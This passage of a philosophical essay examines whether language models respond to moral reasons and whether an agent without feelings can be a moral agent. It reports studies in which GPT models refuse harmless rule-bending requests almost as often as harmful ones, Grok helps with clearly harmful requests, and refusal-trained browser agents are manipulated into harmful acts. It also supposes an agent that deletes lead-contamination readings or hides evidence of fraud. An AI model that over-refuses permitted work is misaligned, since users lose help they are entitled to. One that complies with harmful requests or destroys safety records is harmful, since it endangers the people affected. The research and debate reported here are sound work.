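Most research has used much weaker tests. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one measured the models' verdicts on cases, and 52 compared those verdicts with a supposedly correct answer. Sixty-six papers used fixed sets of cases, and only two let a model act in a changing situation. Although 33 papers asked models to justify their verdicts, none investigated whether the verdicts actually rested on those justifications. These studies therefore show that models can often give acceptable answers, but they provide very little evidence about whether the models respond to moral reasons.

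Snoswell and colleagues also complain that nearly all the cases came with the morally important facts already picked out. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) examined how much this helps models. They gave 12 cases from published datasets to six models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked each model to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, connect them to reasons, reach a conclusion, and say what else it would need to know. Twenty-two members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers kept the best human answer for each case. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs.

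The researchers used these comparisons to estimate a skill score *β* for each source of answers, with the human score set to zero. The probability that a judge prefers a model's answer to the human's is then:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

In the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases, removed morally loaded language, and buried the important facts among irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers. Converting the scores for identifying moral features into probabilities gives:

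| Model | Preferred to the human answer, published cases | Preferred to the human answer, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No reliable difference |
| o1 | 56% | No reliable difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

The models did about as well as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions about the new cases, so their weakness seemed to be in noticing what mattered. But the new cases differed from the old ones in several ways, any of which could have caused the drop. The judges may also have responded to style. They rated the philosophers no higher than ordinary members of the public, which may mean that the philosophers, surprisingly, reasoned no better or that the judges could not recognise expert reasoning.

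Later work from the same group makes the drop look less important. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* reports results on 1,000 cases, each presented with and without distractions such as irrelevant detail and a surrounding chat transcript. Recent models picked out largely the same moral features either way, but a model with only half a billion parameters did not. This comparison isolates the effect of the distractions, which the earlier experiment could not do. But it measures stability, so a model that overlooked the same feature every time would still score well.

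Lazar also describes a test of whether models' preferences are coherent. The researchers wrote 100 sets of seven statements, and in each set the same reason became steadily stronger. A set might run from saving one life to saving a thousand. When asked directly, the models put the statements in the expected order about 97% of the time. The researchers then had the models choose repeatedly between each statement and 30 unrelated ones. A model with coherent preferences should choose a statement more often when its reason is stronger. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this measure, compared with 10% for a model that had only learned to predict text.

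That is some evidence against Keshet's description of a system with no stable view. But a model can answer that a thousand lives outweigh one and still not give the larger number more weight in a new comparison. The remaining failures of this kind interrupt the pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require, though people would probably not score 100% either.

### Do models act as they judge?

Snoswell and colleagues believe that models understand morality considerably better than they act on it, and cite two studies from 2024. Jain and colleagues found that models' recommendations about calling the police did not consistently follow the norms the models seemed to apply elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues found that models trained to refuse harmful requests were easy to manipulate into carrying them out when they controlled a web browser. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither shows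 how large the gap is today.

A more recent experiment from Lazar's group, "Blind Refusal", closely resembles the case of the records agent. The researchers collected situations from online forums in which people wanted help getting around a rule. They used these to generate cases where helping would harm nobody and either the rule was unjust, illegitimate or absurd, or an exception was justified. They also included control cases, where the model had good reason to refuse. A model that responds to reasons should refuse these much more often than the others.

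OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case. xAI's Grok tended to help in both, including with many clearly harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better, though they also sometimes defended rules that did not deserve it. Lazar attributes the GPT models' refusals to their training rather than a lack of ability. So if a GPT model refused the water company's manager, that alone would be weak evidence that it had weighed the danger to the children. However, the researchers had to decide for themselves which rules deserved obedience, and some people would choose differently.

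Refusing in a conversation is also easier than stopping in the middle of a task. In Anthropic's reruns of that harder case, Claude Opus 4.7 engaged with a real company's system much less often once a notice denied it permission, but further evidence that the company was real made no difference. The model responded to permission, which is a moral reason, but the possible harm to the company seems to have influenced it much less. A records agent with the same priorities might obey a rule against deleting the lead readings but delete them if the rule lapsed, even though the children were still drinking the water.

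## Can there be a moral agent without feelings?

Suppose the records agent refuses to delete the lead readings because children are drinking the water, but would have deleted them if the samples had come from the calibration bottle. It seems to have acted for a moral reason. Now suppose it has never felt anything, so it doesn't know what it is like to be ill, and it is neither sorry for the children nor pleased to have protected them. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent could deserve praise for refusing, or blame if it had complied. This question doesn't depend on whether any existing AI system has feelings.

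### Why feeling might be necessary

Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, sets out two standard requirements. A moral agent must choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong requires understanding concepts such as "wrong", grasping basic moral principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma admits that none of these requirements mentions consciousness, but he thinks they presuppose it because only a conscious being can deliberate or understand. He also argues from accountability that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel states such as pride and shame.

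Véliz (2021) makes a different argument in *Moral zombies*. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends as we do, but without empathy or guilt. Suppose it steps on your foot, and moves when you tell it that this hurts. If it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason you gave. For a moral agent, a reason is something that matters, and she thinks nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. Such a being could keep a list of weighted values without valuing anything on it. To change its behavior for a reason, it would have to feel moved by that reason.

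Véliz also predicts that unfeeling machines will misjudge cases because they follow proxies for morality. A machine told not to make people cry will get vaccination wrong, and adding an exception for vaccination will not help with the next unforeseen case. This criticism fits a program that follows a rulebook better than a language model. But even if a language model judged every case correctly, Véliz could still be right that nothing matters to it.

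Rodogno (2016) objects that a being without moral emotions would miss part of what "wrong" means. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) explains this objection through an analogy with colour. A blind woman uses a device to learn the frequency of the light reflected by whatever she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw, but she can't fully grasp why some colours are calming, because that depends on how they look.

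### Semler's four conditions

Semler rejects all three arguments. She argues that a being without phenomenal consciousness could have each of four capacities that moral agency requires. Such a being would still need what philosophers call access consciousness, which means having information that it can use in memory and reasoning.

Her first condition is intentional action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. These often come without any feeling. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich relies on the belief that Switzerland is a country, but believing that doesn't feel like anything. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel like anything either.

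The second is having moral concepts, which for Semler means being able to use them accurately and in sophisticated ways. Pain is the hardest case, and she grants that a being that has never felt it lacks part of the concept, but nobody has the whole of any concept. We already rely on a third-person version when we think about somebody else's pain. An agent that has never felt pain could still know what causes it, that people want it to stop and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations. Rodogno's blind woman surely has the concept of red, and she can also learn that blue calms people and even how it affects their brains.

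Responsiveness to moral reasons, the third condition, has three parts. Suppose a man can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would hurt nobody. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the quick route, and let that reason change what he does. People usually do this with the help of feelings, but Semler warns against concluding from this that feelings are necessary. Feelings can also mislead us, and we sometimes have to decide against them.

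The fourth condition, moral understanding, requires more than following moral rules. Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's account, in which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why, explain it in their own words, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. None of this seems to require feeling. Critics reply that nobody can grasp a harm without having experienced something like it. But we understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like. And someone who has been sad but never depressed can't claim on that basis to understand another person's depression.

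The argument is weakest here, because everyone in these examples feels a great deal. The traveller has one belief that comes without a feeling, and the people thinking about octopuses lack one kind of experience. Neither case shows that a being with no experiences at all could believe or understand anything. Véliz can accept every example, since she requires only some acquaintance with pleasure and pain, from which we can extrapolate to experiences we have never had.

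Semler calls her claim partly speculative, because no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. At this point she mainly tries to shift the burden of proof to her opponents, who would have to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how having felt pain helps anyone understand morality more broadly. The second demand is fair, because having felt pain does little to explain why, for example, it is wrong to rig an election.

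Semler also imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers compensation. She sees no reason to excuse it merely because it doesn't feel the victim's pain. Véliz would deny that the zombie understands its own explanation, so the example doesn't settle their disagreement. If Semler is right, experiments that change one moral fact at a time test much of what moral agency requires, but if Véliz is right, a system could pass them all and still not be a moral agent.

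### What could move an agent that feels nothing?

An agent might know that deleting the readings is wrong and still have no inclination to keep them. Véliz follows the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that beliefs alone never move us to act morally and that we also need passions.

Semler answers that most philosophers reject the theory that people always act for their own pleasure. We sometimes do things because they are right, or to benefit someone else, however they make us feel. She concludes that an agent without feelings could still be morally motivated. It could want other people's lives to go well, and it might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since satisfying them would give it no pleasure.

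The point about pleasure doesn't answer Hume, because a feeling can drive an action without being its goal. A woman who jumps into a river to save a stranger isn't seeking pleasure, but she may still need to feel alarm or sympathy before she will jump. Semler's point about desire is a better reply. On a view of desire like Stalnaker's, an unfeeling agent can have desires, so it isn't moved by belief alone. Hume described calm passions as "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation". He didn't deny that we feel them, but if we recognise them mainly by their effects, it is unclear what the feeling adds to the motive.

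Véliz could reply that a state that produces helpful actions isn't the same as caring. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) offers an account of the difference that doesn't mention feeling. It starts from the political philosopher John Rawls, who required citizens to act from principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. Rawls was contrasting such citizens with people who keep the rules only while it suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the trouble with these people is that they are unreliable, not that they lack warmth. People who act from justice are then those disposed to act justly in a wide range of circumstances, including those where injustice would benefit them. Researchers could test a machine for this disposition more thoroughly than they could test a person, for example by comparing its choices when it belongs to a majority and to a minority.

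Reliability alone is too weak a standard, however. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar list software that intercepts an agent's forbidden actions among the mechanisms that might produce it, but such a filter would not give the records agent any concern for the children. The agent has to keep the readings because it recognises why deleting them would be wrong. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar partly address this by suggesting that a system's internal activity be examined to see whether its principles really motivate it. But this requirement, much like Fischer and Ravizza's, concerns what causes the action, and an unfeeling agent could meet it.

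### What psychopaths know

Psychopaths show little guilt, remorse or sympathy, though many are intelligent. Véliz cites them as evidence that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. If they also failed to understand what makes an act wrong, that would support Rodogno's claim about moral emotions.

The best-known evidence comes from a task that psychologists first used with children. As *Psychopaths and blame* explains, children as young as three say that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong even then. They treat the rule against talking as a convention and the one against hitting as moral. In 1995 James Blair gave such a task to patients in psychiatric hospitals who were legally classed as having psychopathic disorder. The patients had trouble telling the two kinds of rule apart, according to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*.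 One explanation is that people who don't empathise with victims fail to see suffering as a reason that holds whatever an authority says.

But this explanation suggests that Blair's patients would say hitting was fine with permission, when in fact they tended to say that nothing was, not even breaches of convention. Patients who hope to be released have a motive for condemning everything. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tested 109 imprisoned offenders with a forced-choice version of the task, designed to make such strategic answers less likely. Offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance, but some components of psychopathy did.

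The results of other studies are mixed. Studies using standard moral dilemmas have often found no deficit linked to psychopathy in judgements about harming people. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* did find a difference among members of the public with many psychopathic traits when it separated judgements about causing emotional distress from those about causing physical harm. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some people what they found acceptable and others what society would accept. Its results suggested that psychopathy affects people's own standards as well as their understanding of social norms.

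The problem may lie more in motivation. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites studies in which people with psychopathic traits were more willing than others to sacrifice one person to save several, but no more likely to judge this right. Such people would resemble an agent that judges well but acts badly. This pattern is a better fit for Véliz's claim that feeling moves people to act than for Rodogno's claim about concepts.

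We can't infer much from either result about a being that has never felt anything, because psychopaths feel pleasure, pain and anger. Véliz accepts that they do, and replies that feeling pain and pleasure is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. Semler suggests that psychopaths may be bad moral agents, or that their poor self-control, rather than their lack of empathy, explains their conduct. Psychopaths also have selfish desires, which sympathy normally restrains. A machine might lack both sympathy and strong selfish desires.

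### Autism and brain damage

Jeanette Kennett's *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) argues the opposite, that moral agency doesn't depend on empathy. Psychologists had described autism, too, as a lack of empathy, yet many autistic people deliberate about right and wrong and take morality seriously. Kennett concluded that Kant, who based morality on reason, was closer to the truth than Hume.

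Semler recounts Elisa Aaltola's objection that "empathy" covers two abilities. Cognitive empathy is representing what someone else feels, and affective empathy is feeling it with them. According to the research Aaltola relies on, autistic people tend to have trouble with cognitive but not affective empathy, while psychopaths show the reverse. Kennett's example would then show that people with weak cognitive empathy can be moral agents, but not that an unfeeling machine could be one. Aaltola infers that moral agency needs affective empathy, but that doesn't follow, because psychopaths also differ from most people in other ways. In any case, autistic people have feelings, so their moral conduct can't show that morality is possible without them.

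Brain injuries come closer to removing emotion from an otherwise capable person. *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements* (Michael Koenigs and colleagues, 2007) tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region associated with poor play in the Iowa Gambling Task. The patients answered most kinds of moral question much as other people did. But they more often approved of appalling acts that were the only way to prevent a greater harm, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill a group of hiding villagers.

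Emotion therefore seems to influence some moral judgements, but the patients kept most of their moral judgement despite the damage. It isn't clear that they got the dilemmas wrong. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on welfare, would say they answered correctly and disgust misled everyone else.

These patients had normal emotions when they first learned right from wrong. In *Arrested Development* (2014), Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues studied people who had suffered similar damage early in life. The people with early damage were more likely than others to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting people for their own benefit, whereas patients injured as adults rejected such acts. The study compared only a few patients, but it suggests that people need emotion more to learn moral standards than to apply standards they already have.

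A language model doesn't learn morality as a child does. It learns from an enormous amount of writing by people who felt guilt and sympathy and recorded what those feelings had taught them. In that respect it may be more like the patients injured as adults, who kept what they had already learned. The early injuries show that one way of learning morality fails without normal emotion. That looks like a problem for a being that never had emotions, but it leaves open whether learning from other people's accounts could work instead.

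### What does the feeling add?

None of these human cases separates felt emotion from its function. When an injury or a disorder weakens someone's guilt, it weakens both an unpleasant experience and a process that directs attention, helps the person learn and favours some actions over others. If the person then judges or behaves worse, the weakened process could explain it. Such evidence can show that moral agents need affective processes, but not that they need to feel anything. A machine might have these processes without the feelings. Steering with emotion vectors changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, and researchers could measure the change without establishing whether the model felt anything.

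Several of the philosophical arguments also turn out to be about function.

| What emotion might be needed for | What would meet the need | Could something unfelt meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that someone is in danger | A signal that marks harm as important | Yes |
| Acting on a moral judgement | A state that favours helping over the alternatives | Yes, unless caring is felt by definition |
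| Learning from other people's distress | A signal that makes harmful acts less likely in future | Probably |
| Knowing what pain is like | Having felt pain | No |
| Suffering shame or punishment | An unpleasant experience | No |

Véliz quotes David Shoemaker's remark that without emotional investment "all options are on an equal footing". This suggests that an agent needs some way to rank its options. If the records agent gives the children's health more weight than the manager's convenience, its options are not on an equal footing, whether or not it feels anything.

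Conversely, someone can know what pain is like and be unmoved by it in others. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that psychopathic people react to a threat when they attend to it, as their startle reflex shows, but don't seem to use emotional information in later decisions. So a machine that could suffer would not necessarily take anyone else's suffering into account.

Véliz's best remaining argument is that an unfeeling agent wouldn't know what pain is like. It would then be missing something, but this matters to moral agency only if the experience affects whether the agent can recognise a wrong and avoid it for that reason. If an unfelt affective process could do everything that feeling does for our judgement and motivation, the only claim left is that caring must be felt to count as caring. Behavioural experiments couldn't refute that claim, and Véliz's examples illustrate it more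 than they support it.

### A wrongdoer that nobody can wrong

Philosophers have normally assumed that every moral agent is also a moral patient, as *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. Floridi and Sanders called an agent that was not a patient "utterly unrealistic", because it would have to affect the world without the world being able to affect it. But people can affect a machine by switching it off or rewriting its memory, and whether this could wrong the machine is a separate question. If moral patients have to be conscious and moral agents don't, an unfeeling machine could be an agent without being a patient.

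Suppose the records agent gives in and deletes the readings, and children fall ill. If it is a moral agent, it owed the children honesty and has wronged them. But if it is not also a moral patient, the company does not wrong it by later deceiving it about what happened and wiping its memory. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, calls such a being a "moral anomaly". It might reliably behave with moral competence, but it would be unable to care about being wrong or being wronged.

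Punishing an unfeeling agent would also be odd. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be only a show of punishment, because losing freedom punishes only a being that values freedom. This doesn't seem to rule out accountability, though Himma would take it as a sign that the robot was never accountable. A man who commits a murder and dies the same night is still to blame, even though nobody can punish him. Holding someone responsible also involves demanding an explanation, an apology, compensation and better conduct, and an unfeeling agent could provide at least some of these. Semler thinks such an agent could also be praiseworthy, even if praise meant to make it happy would be out of place.

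Still, an apology without remorse would leave many victims dissatisfied, because they want the wrongdoer to feel bad about what it did. Some theories of responsibility, including P. F. Strawson's, treat such emotions as central, and Semler concedes that her argument won't persuade people who accept those theories. For them, an unfeeling agent could at most be answerable in the limited sense that it can explain and correct its conduct.

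Another response is that an agent without feelings can still be wronged. For Rawls, a person has a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine could in principle have both without feeling anything, and that it would then have valid claims on us. Deceiving it, for example, might wrong it by interfering with ends it had reason to pursue. They don't think that current systems have these capacities, and they expect that the claims of artificial persons would differ greatly from ours. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) discusses the related view that agency is enough for moral patienthood, even without consciousness. It calls this view far from secure, since many philosophers disagree, but says it would be rash to dismiss it.

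Philosophers who require feeling for moral agency avoid the anomaly, but their view has a strange consequence too. A moral zombie could plan a fraud, predict that its victims would lose their homes, and hide the evidence, and on Véliz's view it would have done no more wrong than a hurricane does. She would blame whoever designed, deployed and supervised it, and she worries that blaming machines will let those people escape blame. Her worry is reasonable, because the mock jurors moved an AI's share of the fault onto victims and users. That is a reason to keep blaming the people, but it doesn't show that the machine is blameless. We can blame both an employee who commits fraud and the negligent manager who supervised them.
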